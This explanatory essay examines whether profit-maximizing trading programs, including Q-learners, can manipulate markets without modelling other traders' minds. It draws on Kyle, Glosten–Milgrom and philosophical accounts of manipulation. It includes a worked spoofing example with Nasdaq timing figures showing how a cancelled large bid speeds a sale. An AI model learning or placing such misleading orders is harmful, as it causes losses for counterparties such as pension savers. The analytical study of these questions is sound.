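# Manipulation without understanding in automated trading

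## How orders, prices and trading programs work

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, currencies, futures and other assets, choosing a price, a quantity or a moment without a person approving each order. Some follow rules that a programmer wrote. Others, called optimizers, adjust their own actions to raise a score, usually trading profit. Market manipulation, in ordinary usage, means interfering for gain with prices or with what other traders believe about supply and demand, and the law has mostly treated it as something a person does on purpose. But an optimizer that only maximizes profit can end up placing orders that mislead other traders, start price runs or keep prices uncompetitive, even though it has no representation of what other traders think. Whether that is manipulation, and whether it can change what people do, depends first on how a market turns orders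 into prices and on what information a learning program receives from the market.

### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use electronic order books, according to *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015). An order book is the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices, visible to other traders. Plenty of trading happens outside order books. In Britain, only 27% of the value of share trading went through central order books in October 2026, according to figures from the markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported by Jakubowski (2026) in *FCA*.

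A limit order states a quantity and a price and stays in the order book until another order matches it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. Limit orders at the same price form a queue, and the exchange fills them in the order they arrived. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this rule for a program that learns to trade under it.

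Suppose the book for one share looks like this, with prices in dollars:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.04 | 600 |
| Sell | 10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | 10.02 | 300 |
| Buy | 10.00 | 500 |
| Buy | 9.99 | 400 |
| Buy | 9.98 | 700 |

The best bid is the highest price at which anyone offers to buy, here 10.00. The best ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, here 10.02. The spread is the gap between them, here 2 cents, and the mid-price is halfway between them, at 10.01. Depth is the quantity waiting to trade, here 1,600 shares on the buy side and 1,400 on the sell side.

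One more number matters a good deal for what follows. Volume imbalance compares the quantities at the two best prices:

volume imbalance = (buy volume − sell volume) / (buy volume + sell volume)

The imbalance runs from near −1, when almost all the volume is on the sell side, to near 1, when almost all of it is on the buy side. In this book it is (500 − 300) / (500 + 300) = 0.25, a mild tilt towards buying.

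Now let five things happen, one after another.

| Event | Best bid (shares) | Best ask (shares) | Spread | Mid-price | Depth, buy / sell | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.00 (500) | 10.02 (300) | 0.02 | 10.010 | 1,600 / 1,400 | 0.25 |
| Limit order to buy 100 at 10.01 | 10.01 (100) | 10.02 (300) | 0.01 | 10.015 | 1,700 / 1,400 | −0.50 |
| Its owner cancels it | 10.00 (500) | 10.02 (300) | 0.02 | 10.010 | 1,600 / 1,400 | 0.25 |
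| Market order to buy 400 | 10.00 (500) | 10.03 (400) | 0.03 | 10.015 | 1,600 / 1,000 | 0.11 |
| Limit order to sell 1,600 at 10.03 | 10.00 (500) | 10.03 (2,000) | 0.03 | 10.015 | 1,600 / 2,600 | −0.60 |
| Its owner cancels it | 10.00 (500) | 10.03 (400) | 0.03 | 10.015 | 1,600 / 1,000 | 0.11 |

The market order bought all 300 shares at 10.02 and the last 100 at 10.03, so the buyer paid 10.0225 on average and the best ask rose by a cent. The price impact of an order or trade is the change in price it causes; here the mid-price rose by half a cent. A price can also move without a trade. The small limit order to buy at 10.01 landed inside the spread and raised the mid-price by half a cent until its owner withdrew it.

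The order to sell 1,600 shares changed the imbalance from 0.11 to −0.60 without changing the best prices or the spread, and cancelling it returned the imbalance to 0.11. The order's owner sold nothing, but while the order was in the book it was a binding offer, and a buyer could have bought all 1,600 shares.

Part of an order can trade immediately while the rest waits in the book. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) describes a case in which a trader sends an order to buy 2,000 Microsoft shares at up to 24.08 dollars when the best ask is 24.069. The trader immediately gets 1,700 shares from sellers within that limit. The order for the other 300 stays in the book and becomes the new best bid.

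### What the imbalance predicts

Gould and Bonart tested whether the imbalance predicts the next move of the mid-price. They sampled 100 price changes per day for each of ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks throughout 2014, and recorded the imbalance at a random moment before each change. When the imbalance was near zero, the mid-price was about equally likely to rise or fall. When the imbalance was close to 1, the probability of a rise was about 0.8 to 0.9 for stocks priced below 50 dollars, and about 0.6 to 0.7 for stocks priced above 100. For a cheap share, the minimum price step of one cent is large relative to the share price, and long queues build up at each price.

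Their fitted curve for Microsoft puts the chance of a rise at 57% when the imbalance is 0.11 and at 18% when it is −0.60, the figure after the large sell order in the example.

This is partly mechanical, because the best bid falls when the queue of buyers there runs out, and a short queue runs out sooner than a long one. The rest comes from what traders do. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a study by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas of orders placed to be cancelled, sorts Nasdaq order books from April 2023 into buy-heavy (imbalance above 1/3), sell-heavy (below −1/3) and neutral. In Apple shares, market orders to buy arrived about 0.53 times a second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.06 times a second when it was sell-heavy. The orders were smaller when the book was buy-heavy, averaging 62 shares against 146, but traders still bought almost four times as many shares per second.

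Both sets of figures show that order books and prices move together in ordinary trading, so a trader who ignored the book would miss useful information. They don't prove that adding an order to a book causes the price to move, because the same news may move both the book and the price.

### Why it is reasonable to react to an order

Economists gave the standard explanation in 1985, in two models of trading among people who are not equally well informed.

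Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, describe a dealer who posts one price to buy and one to sell, and meets customers one at a time without knowing who they are. Some customers know something about the asset's value, while others trade for other reasons, such as a need for cash. The dealer loses money to informed customers and must earn it back from the rest, so the two prices differ. This gap, called the spread, appears even if the dealer has no costs and competition holds expected profit at zero.

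In a simplified example, an asset will turn out to be worth 110 or 90, with equal probability, and one customer in five knows which. Informed customers buy if it is 110 and sell if it is 90; the others are equally likely to buy or sell. If the value is 110, the next customer buys with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it is 90, the next customer buys with probability 0.4. A purchase therefore raises the probability of 110 from 0.5 to 0.6, and the dealer's estimate of the value from 100 to 102. So the dealer asks 102 and, by the same logic, bids 98. In Glosten and Milgrom's terms, the ask is already the estimate the dealer will hold if the next customer buys.

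After someone buys at 102, the dealer uses the new odds to quote a bid of 100 and an ask of about 103.85. The dealer can't tell whether the buyer had inside knowledge or tossed a coin, so the quotes are the same either way.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, puts the idea into one line. A single insider knows the asset's value, other traders buy and sell at random, and market makers (traders who post both buy and sell offers and earn the gap between them) observe only the total of what everyone else orders. They set the price at

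price = starting price + λ × net order flow

where net order flow is purchases minus sales and λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. In equilibrium, as Kyle (2023) restates it, λ is half the uncertainty about the asset's value divided by the typical size of the random trading, with both measured as standard deviations.

Suppose the starting price is 50 dollars, the value has a standard deviation of 2 dollars, and the random trading has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then λ = ½ × 2 / 1,000 = 0.001, or a tenth of a cent per share. In this model, an insider who knows that the true value is 52 dollars does best by buying 1,000 shares, because a larger purchase would raise the price enough to reduce the insider's expected profit. If the random traders buy another 500 shares on balance, the flow is 1,500 shares and the price rises to 51.50 dollars.

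Now suppose that the true value is 50, the insider stays out, and the random traders happen to buy 1,500 shares. The price still goes to 51.50. That price is wrong in this instance, but the market makers have made no mistake, because their rule is right on average, given how often a flow of that size comes from someone with inside information.

A manipulator exploits that gap between the average order and a particular one. Market makers and other traders respond to an order with no information behind it as they would to an informed one, and it would be a mistake for them to stop responding to orders. Misleading orders work best where most orders carry information, because a market with a lot of uninformative trading reacts less to each order. If the random trading in the example doubled to 2,000 shares, λ would halve.

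Both models deal with orders that trade immediately, and Glosten and Milgrom deliberately left out limit orders. Cartea and colleagues draw on later theory to extend the argument to orders waiting to trade. When a large sell order joins the queue at the best ask and no new buyers appear at the best bid, traders tend to react as they would to bad news about the asset.

### Programs that follow rules and programs that learn

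Many trading programs follow fixed rules. One common type, TWAP (time-weighted average price), splits a large order into equal pieces and spreads them over a set period. To sell 6,000 shares in an hour, it might sell 100 every minute. A fixed rule can also depend on the state of the book, such as a rule to buy whenever the imbalance rises above 1/3. Reading the rule shows why such a program placed an order.

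A learning program starts without such a rule. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the economist Itay Goldstein, whose experiments put learning programs into simulated markets, stresses that these programs find their own strategies by trial and error, including ones that the people who deploy them would not have thought of. This is called reinforcement learning, and the simplest version to follow by hand is Q-learning.

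Q-learning needs three things. A state is a description of the situation, such as "holding 100 shares, book buy-heavy". An action is something the program can do there. A reward is the number that comes back afterwards, here profit in dollars. The program keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, written Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward will follow in the long run from taking action a in state s. The entries may all start at zero or at random. After each step the program corrects one of them:

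new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × best Q(s′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and best Q(s′) is the highest entry in the table for that state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Suppose the program is in the state above, holding 100 shares with the book buy-heavy, and its table lists 2.10 for waiting, 2.00 for posting a limit order to sell and 1.20 for selling at once with a market order. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, which here is waiting. On perhaps one turn in twenty, it picks an action at random. This is called exploration, and without it the program would never correct an entry that was too low. Programmers usually reduce exploration as the estimates become reliable.

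On this turn the random pick is the limit order to sell. A buyer takes it, the program books a profit of 1.50, and it moves to the state "no shares, book neutral", where the best entry is 3.00. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the sum goes like this:

- what the step turned out to be worth: 1.50 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 4.20
- the error in the old estimate: 4.20 − 2.00 = 2.20
- the new entry: 2.00 + 0.1 × 2.20 = 2.22

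One trade has changed what the program will do the next time it reaches this state. The value of posting the sell order is now 2.22 and the value of waiting is 2.10, so the program will post the order unless it explores.

The γ term also passes value backwards along a chain of steps. An action that earns nothing, or loses a little, gets a high entry if the states that tend to follow it are profitable, without anyone having to program the link between the early step and the later one.

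That calculation used a state, an action, a payoff and the next state. The program had no data on the buyer's name, whether the buyer was a person, or why the buyer wanted the shares. Buyers' habits still affect the table, since the entry for posting sell orders into a buy-heavy book will be high if buyers turn up in such books. If they stopped turning up, the entry would fall, but the table would not record why.

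Programs built for real order books have far more states than a table can hold, so their designers often use a neural network to estimate the values. The inputs can still be few. In the model of Cartea and colleagues, the learned strategy depends only on the market maker's own inventory and the imbalance of the book. In *Agentic Limit Order Books*, Rosenzweig (2026) simulates a market of learning agents that react to prices and quantities near the top of the book, completed trades, their own fills and a timer. Rosenzweig also writes that today's trading agents "infer competitor intent", but the simulation's inputs don't include anyone's intent, so the agents can learn about their rivals only from how the book moves.

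### Who is on the other side, and how much of this is live

The counterparties to all these orders are people and programs acting for people. A private investor, a program selling shares for a pension fund and a market maker's quoting program can all have orders in the same queue. If the pension fund's program reacts to a misleading order, the fund's savers bear the loss, even if no person looked at the order book. Goldstein expects human traders to stay in the market because they have sources of information algorithms lack.

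Programs do much of the trading. International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) describes high-frequency trading, in which programs send and cancel orders faster than any person could, as embedded in financial markets. Goldstein points out that researchers lack data on which market players rely on which algorithms, so any figure for the current automated share is an estimate. Such a figure also would not distinguish between programs that learn and programs that follow fixed rules.

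There is better information on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some freedom over how. The Bank of England and the FCA asked firms about them for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in a series. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) puts adoption of AI in general at 86%. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that follows the Financial Times, reports that 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

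Rosenzweig's claim that rule-based algorithms are "now giving way to fully autonomous" trading looks premature, at least for large regulated firms, and other reports from November 2026 support this view. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers a survey in which nearly half of the capital-markets firms had generative AI in production. *Next-gen FX* (Parsons, 2026) reports that banks use language models such as Claude to help build bots that answer clients' requests for currency quotes. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) thought that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while.

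Only about 100 firms completed the British survey, they reported on themselves, and the answers leave out anyone the two authorities do not regulate. A firm could also keep AI agents out of its trading but use a smaller learning component to adjust the timing or price of its orders, and the published figures on agents might not show this. For now, most evidence on how learning programs trade comes from simulated markets and from models fitted to real order books.

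## What counts as manipulation and what counts as understanding

Whether a program with no data on other traders' beliefs can manipulate those traders depends partly on what manipulation means, and neither economists nor philosophers have settled on a definition. "Understanding" also needs a definition, because a program can store a great deal of information about a market without storing any about anyone's mind.

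### What economists mean by manipulation

Economists usually classify manipulation by its means. The most familiar kind uses information. Someone buys a share, spreads a false report that makes it look valuable, and sells to the people who believed the report. Trades alone can also manipulate a price. Allen and Gale showed in *Stock Price Manipulation* that a trader with no special knowledge can profit just by buying and selling when other investors think the trader may know something. Manipulation through quotes uses orders waiting in the book, which can change what other traders do even if nobody fills them. Spoofing, which means posting orders one intends to cancel before they trade, is an example.

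A program that can only send orders can't spread a false report, but it can still mislead by trading against its own apparent interest. According to *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021), such trading puts false information into the market and helps to create an artificial price.

Honest traders also use trades and quotes, so these alone don't identify a manipulator. Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, proposed a test based on harm and intent. Under their test, a strategy counts as illegal manipulation only if the trader intends a scheme that makes prices less accurate and also makes the market less liquid, meaning that other people find it harder to trade without moving the price.

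In slides for a talk on the paper, Kyle and Viswanathan (2009) applied the test to particular strategies. Cornering a market, as the Hunt brothers tried to do with silver in 1979 and 1980, fails because it makes prices less accurate and the market less deep. Trading on private information passes because it makes prices more accurate, even though it makes the market less deep. Hedging also passes because it makes trading easier for others, though it may add noise to prices. Kyle and Viswanathan also considered bluffing benign, as when a trader with good news about a company sells a few shares in the middle of a buying campaign. They did not define manipulation as deceit, partly because a public cartel such as OPEC can exploit its power over prices without deceiving anyone.

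Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, find this test too narrow. A strategy that badly damaged liquidity but slightly improved the accuracy of prices would not count as manipulation under it. They would instead ask whether one can distinguish a strategy from acceptable trading and show that it does harm, whether it fits the dictionary meaning of manipulation, whether it is profitable often enough to matter, and whether a ban would do more good than damage. None of these questions is about intent, although a trader's purpose may be the only thing that distinguishes a strategy from acceptable trading. The legal scholars Fischel and Ross had gone much further in 1991, when they argued for abandoning the concept of manipulation.

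*A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* quotes Kyle and Viswanathan on the difficulty with intent. They wrote that a legal scheme and an illegal one may involve the same behavior, "differing only perhaps in private information in the mind of the perpetrator". A learning program may have nothing that corresponds to such a mind.

### What philosophers add

Philosophers have mostly written about manipulation between people. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts by describing manipulation broadly as a way of getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good arguments and armed threats also do this, so philosophers try to identify what else manipulation involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of their theories into three families.

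One family of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses or damages the target's reasoning. In the best-known version, manipulation is hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily have noticed. Nagging and peer pressure are hard cases for this view, since the target usually notices both. In markets, the view can cover too much. Traders in an order book generally can't see why anyone posts an order, so a pension fund's honest offer of 1,600 shares hides its purpose as well as a spoofer's does. Narrower wording helps a little. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of conversational AI, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that person. Traders know that everyone else in the market is after profit, but not how a particular order is supposed to produce it.

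On trickery accounts, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential view and then argues against it. The view suits markets well, because a trader who takes a misleading order at face value ends up with a wrong estimate of supply or demand. But its supporters disagree about whether the state has to be faulty by the manipulator's own standards or faulty in fact.

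Pressure accounts of manipulation cover guilt trips and emotional blackmail, where the manipulator makes it harder, but not impossible, to refuse. They apply less easily to an anonymous order book, though a program that responds to every price cut by a rival with a deeper cut is arguably applying pressure.

Several philosophers think manipulation takes less intention than these theories require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marcia Baron's view that it is enough to aim at getting someone to do something while being reckless about how. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. Small children also manipulate their parents before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

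The entry also discusses an algorithm that tries different designs for a website and keeps whichever ones increase purchases. It could easily settle on designs that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that such an algorithm manipulates only in a loose sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". Klenk suggests that manipulation depends on a lack of concern for whether a method of influence gives people reasons, and an algorithm can lack that concern completely. One could also trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care.

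In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation differ. An incentive exists when influencing people would raise the system's reward in training. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects an objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and harm is the damage the influence does to them. They define intent this way to identify systems that reliably act on an incentive, and they deliberately make no claim about whether those systems have theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think.

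The accounts differ a good deal in what they require of the manipulator:

| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | Mental state required |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle and Viswanathan | It damages both price accuracy and liquidity | Intent to pursue the scheme |
| Hidden influence | The target can't readily notice it | None in the simplest version; some versions require a hidden intention |
| Trickery, by the manipulator's standards | It leads the target into a state the manipulator considers faulty | A view about the target's state |
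| Trickery, by objective standards | It leads the target into a state that is in fact faulty | Often an intention to influence |
| Pressure | It makes refusal costly, short of coercion | Usually a deliberate attempt |
| Lack of concern (Klenk) | The influencer ignores whether the method gives the target reasons | Disregard, which may be a mere absence |
| Carroll and colleagues | Some combination of incentive, intent, covertness and harm | At most planning toward an objective |

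Only the version of trickery that relies on the manipulator's standards clearly requires something like a model of minds, meaning an internal representation of what others believe, want or intend.

### Four grades of understanding

A trading program can "understand" other traders in at least four ways. Take a program that has to buy 500 shares and has sometimes posted a large order to sell beforehand. Here is what different programs might have stored about such an order:

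| Grade | What the program stores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | The profit that tends to follow each action in each situation | Posting the sell order is worth 4.10; waiting is worth 3.20 |
| Market model | A forecast of prices or orders | After the sell order, the mid-price falls four times in five |
| Trader model | A record of how particular participants behave | The participant who trades in lots of 300 cuts its bid within a second |
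| Model of minds | What participants believe, want or intend | That participant will think the seller has bad news |

A Q-learning table is the clearest example of reward-only learning. It has no entry for the next price or for any person. A program with a market model can calculate how each action would affect the price and compare the actions before trying them. With a trader model, it can choose when to act based on who is active. A program with a model of minds might also predict that a participant who has just read a reassuring announcement will no longer interpret a large sell order as a sign of bad news, even if that has never happened before.

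Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that a deceiver intends to cause a belief that the deceiver considers false. A program with no representation of beliefs can't deceive in this strict sense, even if its orders badly mislead people. Manipulation is a wider category and doesn't have to involve a false belief.

The grades describe what is inside a program, which may differ from what its programmers put there. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that language models trained only on transcripts of a board game can come to represent the state of the board. A large neural network trained only on profit might similarly form some internal model of the traders it deals with. One can rule this out for a small table of values by reading it, but a network is much harder to inspect.

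### A precedent in animal signals

Biologists faced a similar question about animals that probably have no idea what other animals think. In their 1978 paper "Animal signals: information or manipulation?", Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that when two animals have conflicting interests, a signal is better seen as one animal's attempt to use the other's behavior for its own benefit. Until then, many biologists had described signals as a way of sharing information.

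Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of males of other species as a willing mate would, and eat the males that come. Nothing suggests that the female represents what the male expects. Over many generations, females whose flashes drew more males ate better and left more offspring, so natural selection shaped the flashes as profit shapes a trading program's behavior.

Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, wrote that mind-reading is probably a common condition for manipulation to evolve, but not a necessary one. They argued that animals are vulnerable to manipulation because their senses are tuned to reading others, which gives a manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". Traders who read the order book for information are vulnerable to manipulation for the same reason.

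One can describe all this without mentioning meanings. *A primer on animal communication* (2013) notes that some researchers would drop information and define signals by what one animal does and how another responds. It also gives an example of why responding makes sense. Squirrels distinguish the louder, faster rattles of warm snakes from those of cold snakes, which are less dangerous to them.

The precedent from biology shows that manipulation without a model of minds is a workable scientific concept. The word may still mean something different in a market, because biologists use it without implying blame, while market manipulation can lead to fines.

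### The argument in four premises

With these definitions, the case for manipulation without understanding can be stated as follows:

1. Traders react to orders and prices in regular ways.
2. If a program's profit depends on those reactions, its training rewards it for causing them.
3. The program can find the profitable actions from states, actions and rewards alone.
4. What results is manipulation, even if the program has no model of minds.

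If large orders keep misleading traders, their regular reactions to those orders are likely to weaken and shift rather than vanish. Noble, in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, summarizes Krebs and Dawkins's expectation that manipulative signalers and skeptical receivers among animals would enter an arms race, with signals becoming more and more costly. Something like this should happen in markets too. But traders who ignored every large order would lose money to those who read them, and in Kyle's model uninformative trading weakens the response to orders without ending it. A program that relies on these reactions will therefore have to keep learning.

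A more technical objection to the claim about rewards is that moving a price is not necessarily profitable. Suppose a program buys 1,000 shares in ten lots of 100, starting from a price of 50 dollars, and each lot raises the price by 10 cents. It pays between 50.10 and 51.00 per share, or 50.55 on average. If each lot it then sells lowers the price by 10 cents, it receives 50.45 on average and loses 100 dollars. In training, the program would then receive a negative reward for trades that did cause the price to react.

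But if each sale lowers the price by only 4 cents, the program sells at 50.78 on average and makes 230 dollars. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, explain why sales might move prices less than purchases do. People who buy for ordinary reasons can usually choose when to do it, and they do best to buy at the same time as others like them. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from someone with inside information, so it moves the price more. A trader who has no inside information can profit from the difference.

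*Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) gives a more general condition. When trades have a permanent price impact that does not change over time, the impact must be strictly proportional to trade size to rule out a sequence of trades with unlimited expected profit and negligible risk relative to that profit. The example breaks this condition because purchases and sales have different impacts. Real markets also have fees, spreads and other traders, so a curved price-impact function is not enough to show that a trader could profit. A trader may also profit from the reaction in other ways, for instance through a second position that gains from the price move. How much a program gains from causing reactions therefore depends on the market and on what else the program holds.

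Whether a program manipulates the market also depends on how far ahead it counts profit. If a scheme starts with a small loss, a program that counts only the profit from its next action will never favor it. Carroll and colleagues point out that optimizing over a longer period also gives systems that recommend videos or posts more opportunities for manipulation.

Even a profitable scheme may be hard to find. Suppose a program has ten possible actions and explores on one turn in twenty. On any turn, it has a 1 in 200 chance of exploring and picking a particular action. If a scheme needs three such actions in a row, and none is profitable by itself, the chance is 1 in 8 million. At one decision per second, finding the scheme would take around 340 trading days on average, and by then the market would have changed. In a simulator that runs 10,000 decisions per second, it takes about 13 minutes.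 Whether the program finds a scheme that works therefore depends heavily on where it learns, and on whether the simulated traders react as real ones do. Short schemes are also easier to find, as are schemes whose early steps make some profit, because the program can learn those one step at a time.

The main objection to calling this manipulation is that people manipulate on purpose, and a table of numbers has no purposes. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition of intent that can test this objection. Their co-author Henry Ashton wrote it with algorithms in mind and drew on criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action causes the result, and benefits from it. If the result is the fall in price after a misleading sell order, a Q-learning program has alternatives, benefits from the fall,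 and can observe it when the price is among its inputs. Foresight is doubtful, since the table contains an estimate of profit but no forecast of the price. A program with a market model does forecast the price, so it would meet the whole definition without representing any beliefs.

### Hard cases

A useful test for manipulation is whether an order would still be worth posting if nobody reacted to it. A fund that wants to buy a large stake would usually prefer that others ignore its orders, because their reactions make the rest of the shares more expensive. A spoofer would have no reason to post orders that everyone ignored. The effect on the price can't distinguish the two, because a large honest order can move a price as much as a manipulative one.

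The test needs refining, because a market maker who raises a bid to attract sellers also needs a reaction but misleads no one, since the sellers get the price they see. A manipulative order differs in that it makes money because traders treat it as an ordinary order, when it carries none of the information that ordinary orders carry on average. Bluffing also fits this description. Kyle and Viswanathan may well be right that bluffing is harmless on the whole, but that is a reason to permit it and doesn't show that it isn't manipulation.

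An ordinary thermostat also affects what people do, since they take off their sweaters when it warms the room. But it gains nothing when they do, and it wouldn't change its behavior if they reacted differently. If someone wired it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep switching the machine on as the room got colder. Carroll and colleagues cite Kenton and others, who define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world differently, which excludes devices like the thermostat.

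Suppose a learning thermostat is rewarded for saving energy and can choose what temperature to display. By trial and error, it learns to show 21 degrees when the room is at 19, because people then leave the dial alone. It has no concept of a person or a belief. Most people who found out would still say that the thermostat had been manipulating them, and they would have a point, since the false display persists because of what it makes them do. The same reasoning applies to a trading program that learns only from reward and keeps posting misleading orders because of how other traders respond.

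A program that acts at random might post a well-timed misleading order by accident. Carroll and colleagues use this kind of case to show why a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent can be too broad, because a system that does something harmful once while exploring seems to have done it accidentally. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise uses intent to separate chance from a systematic pattern. This distinction seems right, though the boundary is gradual. The first misleading order is an accident. If it makes money, the program slightly raises its estimate of the order's value and becomes more likely to post it again. By the hundredth time, the program is posting the order because it has been profitable.

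The optimizer can also be a selection procedure outside the program. If a fund runs 1,000 random programs and keeps the ten that made the most money, none of the ten has learned anything, but some may have made money because their orders misled other traders.

The hardest case is a human spoofer and a learning program that send the same orders and cancel them at the same moments. Other traders lose the same amount to each. Both would stop if the orders stopped having an effect, the spoofer at once and the program after enough unprofitable attempts. But only the spoofer is deceiving other traders, because only the spoofer has a belief about what they will think and intends to exploit it. US law requires intent, so it may treat the two differently.

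If only the spoofer counted as manipulating, nobody could tell from the complete record of orders, trades and losses whether manipulation had taken place. It seems better to use "manipulation" for what both the spoofer and the program do to the market, and to treat blame separately. The argument's last premise then holds for a program that has settled into placing misleading orders because they are profitable. The premise fails if a manipulator must have a view of the target's mind, and anyone who uses that definition needs another term for the same conduct. *Emergent manipulation* is a convenient name for manipulative conduct that a system arrives at through optimization, without anyone having designed or requested it.

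### When only programs react

Often the trader on the other side is also a program, such as one selling shares for a pension fund. If a misleading order makes the program accept a lower price, no person has formed a false belief, so it is reasonable to ask whether anyone has been manipulated.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example by Joel Rudinow that comes close. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The man has maneuvered her without changing what she believes, by triggering a rule she has to follow.

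The pension fund's managers resemble the psychiatrist. They decided in advance, for good reasons, to let a program respond to the order book, and someone else's order has triggered that rule to their disadvantage. They are in a worse position than she was, because she could see what was going on. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation of a person. William Riker used the word for arranging a situation so that others' choices produce the result one wants, which would include what the misleading order does to the managers. Claudia Mills would reserve it for influence on what goes on inside someone, which would exclude this case.

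Still, a program's reaction can soon mislead people. When the selling program accepts a lower price, that price appears on other traders' screens, and one of them may take it as bad news and sell. That trader now has a mistaken belief, partly because of the misleading order.

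## Spoofing and layering: orders placed to be cancelled

Spoofing requires a genuine order, which the trader wants filled, and a larger order on the opposite side of the book, which the trader plans to cancel. The larger order is meant to lead others to fill the genuine one.

### A spoof, step by step

Suppose a trader wants to sell 100 shares of a stock. The best bid is $20.00 and the best ask is $20.01, with 300 shares waiting at each price. A market order would sell the trader's shares at once for $20.00. A limit order at $20.01 would earn a cent more per share, but it would wait behind the 300 shares already there. The trader posts the limit order and then adds a large bid to shorten the wait.

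| Step | Best bid (shares) | Best ask (shares) | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.00 (300) | 20.01 (300) | 0 |
| Trader offers 100 for sale at 20.01 | 20.00 (300) | 20.01 (400) | −0.14 |
| Trader bids for 1,500 at 20.00 | 20.00 (1,800) | 20.01 (400) | 0.64 |
| Buyers take the 400 shares at 20.01 | 20.00 (1,800) | 20.02 (300) | 0.71 |
| Trader cancels the bid for 1,500 | 20.00 (300) | 20.02 (300) | 0 |

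The trader has earned one dollar more than a market order would have. An honest limit order might have earned the same dollar, but it would probably have taken longer, and the price could have fallen in the meantime.

Nasdaq figures for April 2023 from Cartea and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time the bid saves. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived 0.176 times a second when the book was neutral and 0.525 times a second when it was buy-heavy. The average wait for the next buyer was therefore 5.7 seconds (1 / 0.176) in a neutral book and 1.9 seconds (1 / 0.525) in a buy-heavy one.

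That comparison flatters the spoofer, because buyers in a buy-heavy book place smaller orders, averaging 62 shares against 111 in a neutral book. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average size gives:

- neutral book: 0.176 × 111.2 = 19.6 shares a second
- buy-heavy book: 0.525 × 62.3 = 32.7 shares a second

At those rates, buyers would need about 20 seconds to buy the 400 shares at 20.01 in a neutral book and about 12 seconds in a buy-heavy one. The wait is 40% shorter in the buy-heavy book, but would be two-thirds shorter if it depended on the arrival rates alone.

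This still ignores sellers ahead in the queue who cancel. Cartea and colleagues also directly estimated how often a limit order trades, allowing for its place in the queue. An order to sell Apple at the best ask traded within one second 12.9% of the time in a neutral book and 19.1% of the time in a buy-heavy one. For Cisco, where orders wait longer, the chance of a trade within five seconds rose from 10.1% to 17.7%. For Tesla it rose only from 62.8% to 67.3%, so a spoofer there would gain little.

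The spoofer risks someone selling into the large planted bid, but sellers hold back when the book is buy-heavy. When Apple's book was buy-heavy, market orders to sell arrived 0.058 times a second and averaged 135 shares, or about 8 shares a second. At that rate, sellers would take 38 seconds to use up the 300 shares ahead of the planted bid, and by then the spoofer would usually have sold the 100 shares and cancelled the bid.

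### Spreading the order over several prices

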